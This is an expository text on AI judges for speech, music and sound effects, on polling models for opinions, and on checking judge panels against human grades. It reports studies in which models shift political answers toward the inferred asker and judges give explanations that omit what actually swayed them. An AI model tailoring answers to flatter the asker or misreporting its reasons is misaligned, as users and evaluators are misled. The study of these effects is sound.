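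Joining the clips works poorly with some models. In *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*, Park, Chan and colleagues (2026) joined a clean clip and a very noisy one and asked six judges which was better. GPT-Audio picked the same position in both orders for 97% of pairs. Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen3-Omni-Thinking did so for every pair, and Gemini 3 Flash for only 5%. Sending the clips separately lowered GPT-Audio's figure to 61%, but it chose the clean clip only 39% of the time. Developers therefore need to test both formats with each judge.

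### Giving a text model measurements

*Hearing Between the Lines* (Chandra, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash with SpeakBench's original human labels. The version given only transcripts matched 59.8% of the labels, and the version given audio matched 51.4%. The labels seem to depend mostly on the words, so AudioJudge's high correlation on SpeakBench is weak evidence that it can grade a voice.

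Chandra and colleagues' own method is called TRACE. It compares two spoken replies without playing them to a language model:

1. A speech recogniser transcribes each reply. Other programs estimate its sound quality, emotion and accent, and measure its pitch, loudness and speed.
2. A text model reads the results and compares the replies on content, sound quality and manner of speaking. For each, it names a winner or says that both are good or both are bad.
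3. A fixed rule combines the three verdicts. For SpeakBench, content comes first and the others break ties. For *S2S-Arena* (2025), a test that puts more weight on delivery, a reply can't get a better overall grade than it gets for content or manner of speaking.

To test TRACE, one person relabelled each dataset using the same four possible answers. The last column of the table gives the score a judge would get by always answering "both bad", calculated from the number of pairs with that label.

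| Verdict | Listening | Transcript only | TRACE | Always "both bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manner of speaking, SpeakBench | 21.4% | 29.8% | 39.6% | 77.1% |
| Overall, SpeakBench | 61.1% | 62.7% | 68.6% | 17.1% |
| Manner of speaking, S2S-Arena | 37.7% | 35.4% | 48.1% | 55.1% |
| Overall, S2S-Arena | 47.5% | 45.9% | 57.0% | 57.6% |

TRACE beat the other two judges in every row, and with GPT-4o it cost about a third as much as judging the audio directly. But on manner of speaking, all the judges did worse than a hypothetical judge that always gives the same answer, because most replies lacked the requested voice and the judges often did not detect this. TRACE's clearest success is its overall accuracy on SpeakBench, where a constant answer does badly.

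A text description can also mislead a judge if a program has already guessed the answer. Park and colleagues gave judges recordings of actors expressing eight emotions, or descriptions of the recordings like those in TRACE. Some descriptions included an emotion classifier's label. The judges named the correct emotion this often:

| Judge | Recording only | Measurements only | Measurements and classifier's label | Recording, measurements and a wrong label |
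|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47% | 18% | 80% | 10% |
| GPT-Audio | 29% | 19% | 80% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 35% | 13% | 80% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 13% | 14% | 69% | 5% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68% | 13% | 80% | 38% |
| Voxtral Small | 17% | 16% | 80% | 0% |

(GPT-4o stood in for GPT-Audio in the two middle columns, because GPT-Audio doesn't accept text alone.)

Pitch, loudness and similar measurements helped very little compared with guessing, which would be right 12.5% of the time. The classifier was right 80% of the time, and most judges copied its label even when it was wrong, although they also had the recording. A majority vote wouldn't have helped, because any three of the five judges other than Audio Flamingo 3 would have reached a correct majority on at most about 5% of the recordings.

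When asked which language the speaker used, the four judges that could identify languages by ear almost always ignored the wrong label. A wrong label is therefore most likely to mislead a judge that can't check it. The task in TRACE involves more than naming an emotion, so copying alone can't explain its results, but a developer should rerun it without the emotion scores to see how much they contribute.

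### Training a judge on people's preferences

SpeechJudge is a version of the open model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B whose developers trained it on people's choices between synthetic clips. It judges only how natural speech sounds. One version compares two clips and explains its choice. The other gives each clip a single score, s, and its training makes the difference between two scores predict the choice:

P(people prefer A) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

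If A scores one point more than B, for example, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 73%.

Song and colleagues tested SpeechJudge on 400 pairs with fairly obvious differences and on their 207 subtle pairs. It matched people's choices on 83.0% of the obvious pairs and 58.5% of the subtle ones. The general models Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-Omni were right on about 80% and 67%, respectively. The obvious pairs came from SpeechJudge's own test collection and the subtle ones from newer speech generators, so its training seems not to have carried over well. A naturalness score also can't show whether nine o'clock is the right time or whether a cheerful voice suits an upset traveller.

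### What speech judges respond to

Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, changed one feature of a recording at a time to see which changes influenced six judges. Two of the judges were Gemini models, and the other four, including both versions of SpeechJudge, were built on Qwen2.5-Omni. Five of the six could compare pairs. Fifteen listeners compared some of the same clips. The table shows how often each group preferred the changed clip, counting a tie as half:

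| Change | Judges | Listeners |
|---|---|---|
| 6 decibels louder | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Richer wording with the same meaning | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Happy instead of neutral | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Sad instead of neutral | 0.40 | 0.22 |

All five judges favoured louder clips and clips with richer wording on average, so a vote among them would keep both biases. People also like louder clips, but turning up the volume doesn't improve a speech generator. The preference for richer wording was mostly the judges' own. Length alone didn't cause it, since padding the shorter sentence with silence or repeating it made the judges like it less.

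The judges' explanations rarely revealed what had influenced them. Loudness affected the choices of UniSRM, one of the judges built on Qwen, but never appeared in its explanations. Most explanations used general words such as "naturalness" and "prosody" (the rhythm and melody of speech). Scoring clips one at a time often hid these biases, so a developer who checks only those scores could miss them.

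Like image judges, speech judges pick winners where people hear no difference. In *SpeechCritic* (2026), a majority of people called a tie on audio defects in 87.9% of pairs, while Gemini called a tie in 57.4%. A judge trained for the task called a tie in 87.8%, so training can correct this.

In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) tested whether judges use tone of voice. They synthesised the same words in two emotions, such as anger and sadness, and wrote a reply to suit each. The judge heard one recording and chose between the two replies. Because the words were the same in both recordings, only the tone could show which reply was better.

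Gemini 3 Pro chose correctly 55.2% of the time, or 65.3% when prompted to attend to emotion. No other judge exceeded 60.1%. The task was also hard for people, whose median accuracy was 63%. In a second task, a user became frustrated at one of two points in a conversation, and the better reply addressed the cause. People were right about 90% of the time, but no judge exceeded 54.5%.

The judges' failures had different causes. When Gemini 3 Pro was given both single-sentence recordings and had to match them to the two replies, its accuracy rose to 91.0%, so it could tell the recordings apart. On items where it correctly named the emotion and chose the right reply when told the emotion in words, it still failed the ordinary task 26% of the time. GPT-4o more often failed to recognise the emotion. For a judge like Gemini, asking for the user's emotion before asking about the reply may help, although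 Miller and colleagues didn't test this as a remedy.

### Music

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?*, tested five open judges on 2,748 clips from 31 music generators. Fourteen music experts had rated the clips from 1 to 5 for musical quality and for how well they matched their prompts. The researchers used four probes:

1. Remove the recording and ask the judge to rate the clip anyway.
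2. Replace the clip with another generator's clip for the same prompt, and check which clip's expert rating the judge's score follows.
3. Play two clips in both orders and ask which is better.
4. Reword the instruction.

The table shows the results of the first and third. The first two columns give the rank correlation with the experts' quality ratings. The last column shows how often the judge's preference, averaged over both orders, agreed with the experts.

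| Judge | With recording | Without | Same position picked in both orders | Agrees with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.13 | 0.03 | 95% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.11 | 0.01 | 69% | 55% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 78% | 50% |
| Music Flamingo | 0.21 | 0.05 | 99% | 66% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.31 | 0.04 | 25% | 67% |

Hearing the music helped every judge somewhat, but none came close to a single expert, whose ratings had a correlation of 0.61 with the average of the other experts' ratings. Much of the experts' agreement was about which generators were good. Among clips from the same generator, this correlation fell to 0.25.

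When the researchers replaced the clip, all five judges' scores for matching the prompt reflected the new clip, but only Audio Flamingo 3's and Qwen3-Omni's quality scores clearly did. Even Qwen3-Omni's quality scores followed the experts' ratings of prompt match much more closely than their ratings of quality. It may be good at recognizing whether a clip is, say, the slow piano piece requested, but poor at judging its quality.

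The wording of the instruction mattered about as much as the choice of judge. Across three versions, Music Flamingo's correlation with the experts' quality ratings ranged from 0.00 to 0.25, and Qwen3-Omni's from 0.13 to 0.31. Qwen2.5-Omni, the weakest of the four smaller judges on the first collection of songs, was the strongest on a second. A developer who relies on one published result to choose a music judge could easily choose a poor one.

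Pairwise comparison, which usually helps with pictures, made some of these judges worse. Audio Flamingo 3 matched the experts' ordering on 66% of pairs when it rated the clips separately, but only 50% when it compared them directly. Position bias can also decide a panel's verdict. Music Flamingo picked whichever clip came second in both orders for 99% of pairs, and Qwen2-Audio did so for 86%. A three-judge panel that included both would therefore pick the second clip in both orders for at least 85% of pairs, regardless of the third judge's votes.

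### Sound effects

For sounds such as engines and birdsong, a judge usually has to decide whether the clip matches its description and how good it sounds. These need separate grades because people's ratings of the two are only weakly related. *Cottage* (Lin, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge called CoTTAGE to give both grades, starting with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and using human ratings of 10,362 clips.

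Gemini 3.1 Pro first wrote explanations for the human scores, and CoTTAGE learned to write an explanation before giving a score. A second stage of training then taught it to rank clips. It scored each clip eight times, which gives an average μ and a variance σ² for the clip. If s_i is one of the scores for clip i, the predicted chance that people prefer it to clip j is

P(i beats j) = Φ((s_i − μ_j) / √(σ_i² + σ_j²))

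where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. (The full formula adds a small constant under the root to avoid division by zero.) The training rewarded scores that predicted people's preferences. If the eight scores vary a lot, the prediction moves towards 50%, so the reward is less extreme when the judge is unsure.

CoTTAGE's rank correlations with people's ratings were 0.59 to 0.66 for matching the description, on four datasets, and 0.56 to 0.61 for sound quality, on two. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.42 to 0.53 for matching and 0.47 to 0.50 for quality. The untrained Qwen model reached only 0.05 to 0.31 for matching, partly because it tended to repeat the description instead of checking it. For example, one clip was a steady drone, but its description was of a motor that speeds up, cuts out and slowly stops. Qwen described a motor stopping and gave the clip 4.5 out of 5. CoTTAGE identified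 the steady drone and gave it 1.8, close to people's average of 2.1.

CoTTAGE doesn't identify when in a clip a fault occurs. Most of the test clips were shorter than 30 seconds, so the results don't show whether it would work on a soundscape that lasts several minutes.

### Panels of different audio models

There is very little evidence on whether different audio models grade better together than alone. To produce training data, Song and colleagues had Qwen3.5-Omni and Step-Audio-R1.1 analyse pairs of clips separately, and a text model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, prompted them to re-analyse passages on which they disagreed. The group was right on 80.9% of the 400 obvious pairs, compared with 79.8% for Qwen3.5-Omni alone. That difference of about four pairs is well within the range of chance, and the group used up to 15 model calls per pair.

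*A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for three text models that graded written descriptions of speech. The panel agreed with the human majority on 85.9% of items, while its individual members did so on 82.3 to 84.8%. The researchers don't claim a significant gain. *What Comes Next?* (2026) averages the speech scores of three audio models. Agreement between pairs of models was 0.73, 0.60 and 0.40, so the models clearly differ, but these figures don't show whether they make different mistakes.

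Nobody seems to have published error correlations for a panel of audio judges. The figures in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* are for text judges only. The audio studies show that models from different makers can share a bias, such as copying the same wrong label or preferring richer wording, but other evidence is mixed. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether three models made more errors when a speaker's words and tone conflicted. On one dataset all three seemed to, though the effect was statistically clear only for GPT-audio. On another, only GPT-audio made more errors.

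Huo and colleagues found no consistent sign that judges built on Qwen preferred speech from Qwen's own generator. This is mildly reassuring about whether judges favor models from their own family, but they tested only four generators.

### Testing a panel on one spoken reply

Suppose the assistant answers the upset traveller in a cheerful voice. The words are right and the recording is clean, but the tone is wrong. A developer can use this reply to test three audio judges, A, B and C:

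1. Measure the delay before the reply, the speaking rate and the loudness with ordinary programs. *Style Amnesia* (2025) takes this approach to speed and volume, and uses trained models only for emotion and accent.
2. Make a copy with a standard loudness and no silence at either end, for every question except those about volume or delay.
3. Ask about the words, the tone and the sound quality in separate prompts. For the tone, include the traveller's recording, because a cheerful voice might suit someone who isn't upset.
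4. Make altered versions of the reply, including one with the same words in a sympathetic voice, and have a few people confirm that they sound as intended.
5. Run every judge on every version.

When the developer asks whether the tone suits the traveller, the judges might answer:

| What the judges receive | Right answer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful reply | No | No | Yes | Yes |
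| Sympathetic reply | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cheerful reply, 6 decibels louder | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Transcripts only | Can't tell | Can't tell | Yes | Can't tell |
| Cheerful reply with the label "sympathetic" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The majority approves the cheerful reply. Judge B gives the same answer without a recording, so it is probably judging the words "I'm sorry". Judge C correctly identifies that it needs the recording, but either doesn't detect the problem or doesn't penalize it. Judge A detects the tone but relies on the false label, so its prompt shouldn't include a label. On this evidence, the developer should leave B and C out of decisions about tone and ask a person to check A's decisions.

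B and C may still be useful for other questions. The developer can test this by changing "nine" to "five" in one copy and adding a hiss over the word in another. Changing the word should affect only the grade for the words. The hiss should lower the grade for sound quality, and perhaps the grade for the words if listeners can no longer make out the time. If the judges will compare replies in pairs, they should also hear each pair in both orders, once as separate files and once joined.

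The developer also has to decide how to combine the three grades. A reply that gives the wrong departure time should fail whatever its other grades are, because a pleasant voice can't make up for that error. One reply can expose faults like these, but measuring how common they are requires a larger labelled sample.

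## Polling models for their opinions

Suppose a developer asks twelve models whether schools should allow image generators, and eight answer yes. The question has no agreed right answer, so the result shows only how these models answered on one occasion.

It is also debatable whether a model has opinions at all. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) uses the word "opinions" for brevity but treats a model's answers as reflecting the people involved in designing the model.

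If the models in a poll reply in free text, someone has to sort the replies into yes, no and neither. A judge model often does this, and its sorting can still be right or wrong. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 sort replies about political statements, and checked it against human labels on 200 replies from two models. GPT-4 was right on 99% of one model's replies and all of the other's, although only ten replies belonged in the "neither" category.

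Sorting replies by strength of opinion is harder. In *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025), the best of 13 candidate judges had an F1 score of 0.77 when it sorted 500 replies into five degrees of support, plus a category for refusals. (F1 combines the share of a category's members that the judge finds with how often it is right when it names that category, and 1 is perfect.) The score rose to 0.88 when "only" and "mostly" in favour counted as one category and "only" and "mostly" against as another. The judge almost never mistook support for opposition.

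### Three polls and their rules

On Opper's *AI Roundtable*, a public website, anyone can write a question and choose which models answer it. In a poll, up to 50 models each answer once, without seeing the other replies. A debate allows up to six models. If their first votes differ, there is a second round in which each model sees the others' names, votes and reasons, and can change its vote. Another model writes a summary at the end, according to Wunderlich's *About the AI Roundtable*.

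Opper's *AI Roundtable stats* (2026) covers 32,219 public sessions up to 19 November. The models reached agreement in 65% of completed sessions and were unanimous in 36%. But Opper counts any majority as agreement, so three models answering a yes-or-no question by tossing coins would reach agreement every time and be unanimous a quarter of the time. Opper also publishes "win rates", which show how often a model's final vote matched the group's choice, and warns that they don't show which models were right.

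A model may change its answer when asked the same question again, so a changed vote in a debate doesn't prove that the other models were persuasive. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by first having each model fill a gap in a sentence 100 times by itself, which shows how much its answers vary. The model then sees other participants' answers.

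The website top3.best asks 12 models from 12 makers for their top three of something, such as castles in Ireland. Its creator describes it in Magic Numbers' *AI Model Groupthink* (2026). The site prompts each model for its independent opinion and tallies the answers like an Olympic medal table. Gemini Flash merges equivalent answers, such as "Rock of Cashel" and "Cashel Rock", which can change the winner. If two models choose sage green for a bedroom, two choose olive green and three choose cream, green wins only if Gemini merges the two greens.

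The site also scores how closely each model matches the consensus of the other eleven, from 0 to 1. After a few hundred questions, the five Chinese models averaged 0.47 and the six American ones 0.38. Part of the gap comes from DeepSeek, which scored 0.59, while the other four Chinese models averaged 0.44. Chinese models make up almost half the panel, so if they share a style, they help create the consensus they are scored against.

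*Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (Shi and Scherrer, 2024) describes the results of an older survey, published by the research organisation FAR AI, in which researchers gave 28 models about 1,400 moral dilemmas in May 2023. Half the dilemmas, such as whether to slow down for a pedestrian, had an obvious answer, and the other half, such as whether to help a dying mother end her life, did not. The researchers asked each question in three forms, with the two actions in both orders.

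This separated certainty (giving the same answer when the question is repeated exactly) from consistency (giving the same answer when the question's form changes). A model that always picks the first option is certain but inconsistent. Most models chose the sensible action in the obvious cases, although 11 of the 28 preferred to fake a foul in a basketball game. In the ambiguous cases, most models split roughly evenly between the two actions, but four large proprietary models had firm and similar preferences. The models are now obsolete, but the distinction between certainty and consistency is still useful.

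### Why so many models pick "serendipity"

A poll of many models may produce few different answers, even to open-ended questions. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked models to "pick a word", and 46% of the answers were "serendipity". The study began with 44 models in July and had grown to 105 by October. Parikh gave the models 96 prompts, eight times each, and most of the prompts asked for one example of a category. Oak made up 95% of the trees named, and hammer 95% of the tools. For 28 of the 96 prompts, a single answer made up at least 80% of the replies.

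Parikh measures conformity by how surprising a model's answers are, given all the other models' answers. If a share p of the others' answers match, the surprise is −log₂ p bits, with a small adjustment for answers that nobody else gave. An answer that matches half of the others scores 1 bit, and one that matches a quarter scores 2. The averages by type of model were:

| Type of model | Number of models | Average surprise (bits) |
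|---|---|---|
| Leading US labs | 53 | 1.54 |
| Enterprise | 7 | 1.56 |
| Chinese labs | 27 | 1.59 |
| Search-based | 1 | 2.03 |
| Small open models | 11 | 2.33 |
| Tuned for a persona or by a community | 6 | 2.50 |

Claude Opus 4.5 was the most conformist model, at 1.00, and Phi-4, a small model, was the least, at 5.30. Mainstream assistants with extensive training after pretraining tended to conform most. Chinese and US models scored almost the same, so the difference between them on top3.best may be specific to the 12 models or the kind of question used there.

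Some of the variety among persona-tuned models was random. When Parikh set the models to give their most probable answer, WizardLM-2's score fell from 3.04 bits to 0.94, making it the most conformist model. Asking for originality has limited effect. When 44 of the models had to name an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian.

People's answers vary much more than models' do. In 14 categories with full human data, the most common answer among models got 75% of the votes, with one vote per model, while the most common answer among people got 34%. The human data came from US undergraduates around 2004, who listed as many examples as they could, and Parikh used the first one each person gave. The comparison is therefore rough, but the gap is large. Someone who gets the same recommendation from three popular assistants has learned little about how many good alternatives there are.

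### What distorts a poll

A forced choice can produce a majority for a view that no model expressed. Opper's Roundtable poll *Do you support the government of the People's Republic of China?* allowed only two answers, "Yes" and "Your execution has been scheduled for August 23rd". The site reported a nine-to-three supermajority for "Yes".

None of the nine gave a reason to support the Chinese government. Five said their vote was not an endorsement or that they had no political beliefs, and the other four picked "Yes" because it was the only option that answered the question. It makes even less sense to read the three votes for execution as opposition. Llama 4 Scout treated the threat as a criticism of the government. Hermes 4 wrote that it would support the government to avoid execution, then chose the execution. MiniMax M2.7 refused to take part, but the site counted its reply as a vote.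 The automatic summary called these three a "rebellious trio". The page also lists 13 models but only 12 votes, with no explanation for the missing one.

Opper's *Would you consider your training and responses to be more left-leaning* required six models to say which way they lean politically, and all six chose left. Four wrote that they did so only because they had to choose, and five referred to studies or audits of language models. The vote therefore partly repeats published research and shouldn't count as six new pieces of evidence for its findings.

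Refusals are common when a prompt permits them. Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire with 62 statements and four degrees of agreement but no neutral option. When the prompt didn't tell them to pick an option, four of the models never gave a valid answer, and the most compliant model gave one for only 76% of the statements. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 63 presented arguments for both sides. Leaving such replies out can distort the result. If four models say yes, two say no and six decline, 67% of those that answered said yes, but only a third of all the models did.

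The order and format of the options also affect models' answers. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models 180 survey questions. They reversed the scale, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. People in 15 countries had answered the same questions, and these changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

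Small changes of wording can have large effects. In Parikh's study, diamond made up 30% of the answers to "Name a gemstone", but 88% when 44 of the models had to name "a precious stone". *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) reports that ending a statement with "maybe?" instead of "right?" raised agreement by an average of 25 percentage points across 45 models. The language of the request also matters. When asked to pick a word, models usually chose "sun" if the request was in Spanish and "cat" if it was in Japanese.

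People who read a poll's results may not see all the instructions the models received. Wunderlich writes that models in a Roundtable poll receive no system prompt and no mention of other models. But when a user polled four models with Opper's *How does this work?*, all four described a required field called "attributedTo", and some explained that it was for crediting another model in a later round. They are unlikely to have invented the same field name independently, so at least in that poll, the models seem to have received instructions that mentioned other participants. CivAI's *AI Opinions*, a demonstration with 20 models, lets visitors see how instructions can influence answers by comparing a model's answers in different roles.

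A single reply can also be a fluke. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but the replies still varied. Eleven models were right on the first try. When Wunderlich asked each of them ten more times, only five were right every time, one was right five times and another was never right.

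### Counting models or makers

The line-up can decide the result even if every model answers consistently. Suppose that six of the twelve models in the schools poll come from one maker, and all six say yes. The other six come from six different makers, and two of those say yes. Counting each model once gives

(6 + 2) / 12 = 67%

Counting each maker once gives

(1 + 2) / 7 = 43%

Most of the models favour image generators in schools, but the models from most makers do not. Both figures are valid. Counting each model equally describes this particular group of models, while counting each maker equally prevents a maker from gaining influence by releasing more of them. Weighting the models by use would instead show what users are likely to hear. If the large maker had 80% of users and the other six makers shared the rest equally, the share in favour would be 0.8 + 0.2 × 2/6, or 87%.

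This is a practical problem for public polls. The ten models that appeared most often on the Roundtable included three versions of Claude Opus, two of GPT and two of Grok. Related models also tend to answer alike. For 56 of 93 models in Parikh's study, the model with the most similar unusual answers came from the same family. About 43 would be expected from the models' general tendencies. Counting by maker doesn't make the votes independent, since models from different makers also resemble one another. The effective-vote formula can't measure this overlap because it only works on questions with right answers.

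### Are the answers stable opinions?

Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers with those of the American public. They gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys and recorded the probability that each model assigned to each option, treating refusals separately. The similarity between a model and the public on a question with N ordered options is

1 − W / (N − 1)

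where W is the average number of steps along the scale by which answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If everyone surveyed answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that always answers "a fair amount" scores 0.67, and one that always answers "not at all" scores 0.

On most topics, the models' answers differed from the public's about as much as Democrats' views differ from Republicans' on climate change. Training on human feedback moved the models' answers towards those of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans. The main results held across different prompt templates and orders of the options. The models' leanings varied by topic, and even generally liberal models gave conservative answers about religion.

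Röttger and colleagues argue that such questionnaires may give unstable results rather than reliably show a model's political position. They asked GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model about the Political Compass statements in ten slightly different ways. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 statements and Mistral on 14. Each model's two most different overall results were farther apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump were on the same test in 2020. When the models wrote a blog post or other free text instead of picking an option, GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 statements, and Mistral on 23.

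Both models, which are weak by current standards, stayed in the test's left-libertarian quadrant under all ten wordings. Röttger and colleagues accept that some answers were stable. They recommend testing models the way people use them and limiting any claim to the setting tested.

*IssueBench*, which Röttger also led, followed that advice and found more stability. It combines 212 political issues with thousands of templates drawn from real requests for writing help, such as "write a blog about". Each of the eight models tested had a usual position, meaning one it took in at least half of its replies, on at least 70% of the issues, and these positions were very similar across models. However, a usual position could be neutral. GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 issues, and it was neutral on 69 of them and for or against on 111.

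*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, makes the stronger claim that large models have coherent values. The researchers had models choose between pairs of outcomes, then tried to assign each outcome a score that would predict the choices. Their evidence is that the predictions improved as models grew larger. Khan and colleagues object that the models were forced to choose, for example between saving ten lives in the United States and saving ten in Nigeria. When they let a model answer that it was indifferent, the main findings did not replicate. A model with no real preference may still lean slightly towards one option, and asking it repeatedly could make that lean look like a firm preference.

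Recent evidence suggests that totals are more stable than individual answers. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), a model recommended a political party to each of 6,022 survey respondents twice. It named the same party both times for 85% of them, and each party's total barely changed between runs. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) had models vote on parliamentary motions. Rewording the prompt changed some of the smaller models' votes but not their overall political pattern. Larger models changed less, although *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) cites evidence that even they are sensitive to paraphrases and to the order of options.

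*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) reports the most favourable result. Five chatbot set-ups scored the long-term effects of 40 actions by US presidents from −5 to +5, twice a day for 30 days. When two set-ups scored the same action on the same day, their scores had opposite signs in only about 4% of comparisons. Three of the five set-ups used Claude models, which may have raised the agreement, but the Gemini and Mistral set-ups also ranked the four administrations in the same order. Vasilyev used the same wording throughout, so the study doesn't address the objection about paraphrases. The services also changed at least three times during the month with little or no notice, and the scores shifted each time.

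Averaging over many questions can't remove an influence that pushes all the answers in the same direction. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) found that the asker's stated politics is a strong influence of this kind. They gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ. When the prompt gave no information about who was asking, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' on 70 to 77% of the questions. When it began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", that share fell to 14 to 43%. A similar opening from a progressive Democrat raised it to 85 to 93%.

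When the researchers didn't say who was asking and had the models guess, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. In a separate test on 30 questions, the models predicted 75% of the time that this unidentified person wanted the Democratic answer. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that standard tests partly measure how models adapt to the person they infer is asking. A model could also misread a user's mention of being conservative as a request to answer as a conservative would, which would make the effect look larger than it is. Either way, the models do lean left under the usual prompt, but that result doesn't show how the same model will answer a user who mentions being conservative.

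Many current models therefore seem to have stable tendencies in a given setting. These tendencies often change with the format or with who is asking, so calling them opinions can suggest more persistence than they have.

### A protocol for a poll

For the question about image generators in schools, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the models before seeing any answers. List each one's maker and exact version, and record the date and settings.
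2. Write about five versions of the question, including some that reverse its meaning, such as "Should schools ban image generators?" *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) uses five direct questions and two open-ended tasks to test whether a model's position on the same political post stays the same. An open-ended task here could be a letter to parents.
3. Offer "yes", "no", "it depends" and "I'd rather not answer", and reverse their order in half the runs.
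4. Ask every version several times in new conversations. With twelve models, five versions, two orders and five runs, this gives 600 replies, or 50 per model. If a model says yes 60% of the time, one reply has a 40% chance of missing its usual answer, while the share from 50 independent replies has a standard error of about seven percentage points.
5. Test whether the asker matters by repeating some runs with a stated identity, such as a teacher who supports the idea and one who opposes it. Report these runs separately.
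6. If a judge sorts free-text replies or merges equivalent answers, have people check a sample that includes plenty of refusals and mixed answers, since these are easy to misclassify.
7. Calculate each model's share of yes, no, mixed and declined answers, and show how much the shares change between versions. If most models switch sides when the wording changes, report that instead of a winner.
8. Give the totals by model and by maker. For the second, average the shares of each maker's models first, then average across makers.
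9. If the models then debate, keep the votes from before and after. Ask the same models again without showing them the other replies, to see how many votes would have changed anyway.
10. Publish every prompt, including any system prompt and required output format, together with the raw replies. Readers of the poll about China could see that its result was meaningless only because Opper had published the models' reasons.

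## Checking a panel against people and reporting the result

A developer can check a panel's grades by having people grade some of the same outputs, which isn't possible with the answers to a poll. The check works only if the sample resembles what the panel will grade and the people agree closely enough with one another.

### Drawing the labelled sample

The simplest sample for people to grade is a random one from the outputs that the panel will grade, with a separate sample for each generator if the aim is to compare generators. If another model has already filtered the outputs, the developer should sample from those that passed the filter. People should give their own verdicts before seeing the panel's.

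A random sample may contain few difficult outputs, so the developer may want people to label extra outputs on which the judges split. The results then need to be weighted by how common each kind of output is. Suppose a panel is unanimous on 80% of pictures and split on 20%, and people label 100 of each kind. If the panel is right on 92 of the unanimous pictures and 60 of the split ones, its accuracy is 0.8 × 92% + 0.2 × 60%, or about 86%. The unweighted figure, 76%, is too low because split pictures make up half of the labelled sample but only 20% of all pictures.

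Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, recommend having at least three people label the same 50 to 100 outputs. With only two people, you can't tell which one is unusual when they disagree. Fifty to 100 outputs are enough to test whether a judge could replace a person, but too few for fine comparisons, because a measured accuracy of 85% on 100 labels has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points.

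After that, labelling more outputs may be better than collecting more labels for each one. Li and colleagues cite a theoretical result that supports this for large labelling budgets, though it rests on particular assumptions about comparisons with two possible answers. A reasonable compromise is to have three or more people label each of about 100 outputs, to measure how well people agree, and one person label each of the rest.

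If there is money for a few more expert labels, the most disputed outputs aren't necessarily the best ones to label, because people may keep disagreeing about them. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) compared ways of choosing items for extra labels in a text task. Its method removed nearly twice as much error as choosing the items with the greatest overall uncertainty. But always choosing the item with the fewest labels so far worked equally well, and that rule needs no model.

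### When people disagree

Suppose three people grade 100 pictures. They are unanimous on 70 and split two to one on 30, so any two of them agree on 80% of the pictures on average. A judge that matches the majority on every picture scores 100% against the majority labels but agrees with each person only 90% of the time on average. The judge's 100% is not comparable with the people's 80%, because the first figure measures agreement with the majority and the second measures agreement between individuals.

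The same gap appears in *DistressBench* (2026), which tests how chatbots support people in crisis. Its panel of three text judges reached a kappa of 0.82 with the majority label of three clinicians and 0.73 with the clinicians individually, while the clinicians reached 0.64 with one another. The panel's verdict is a majority of three, which removes some of the random variation in a single rater's verdicts, so its higher agreement doesn't make it more expert than the clinicians. The panel was the best of 455 that the researchers tried on these labels. When they repeated the selection and tested the chosen panel on tasks left out of it, the kappa was again 0.73, so luck played little part in the panel's score.

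How to handle a split depends on its cause. If people disagree about whether there are three cups or four, they can settle it by looking at an enlarged picture together, and the developer should keep the original labels as a record of how hard the question was. If they disagree about which picture is more attractive, there may be no right answer, and it is better to record that 60% of people preferred the first picture than to label it "better". Excluding disputed outputs from the results makes the panel look more accurate than it will be in use.

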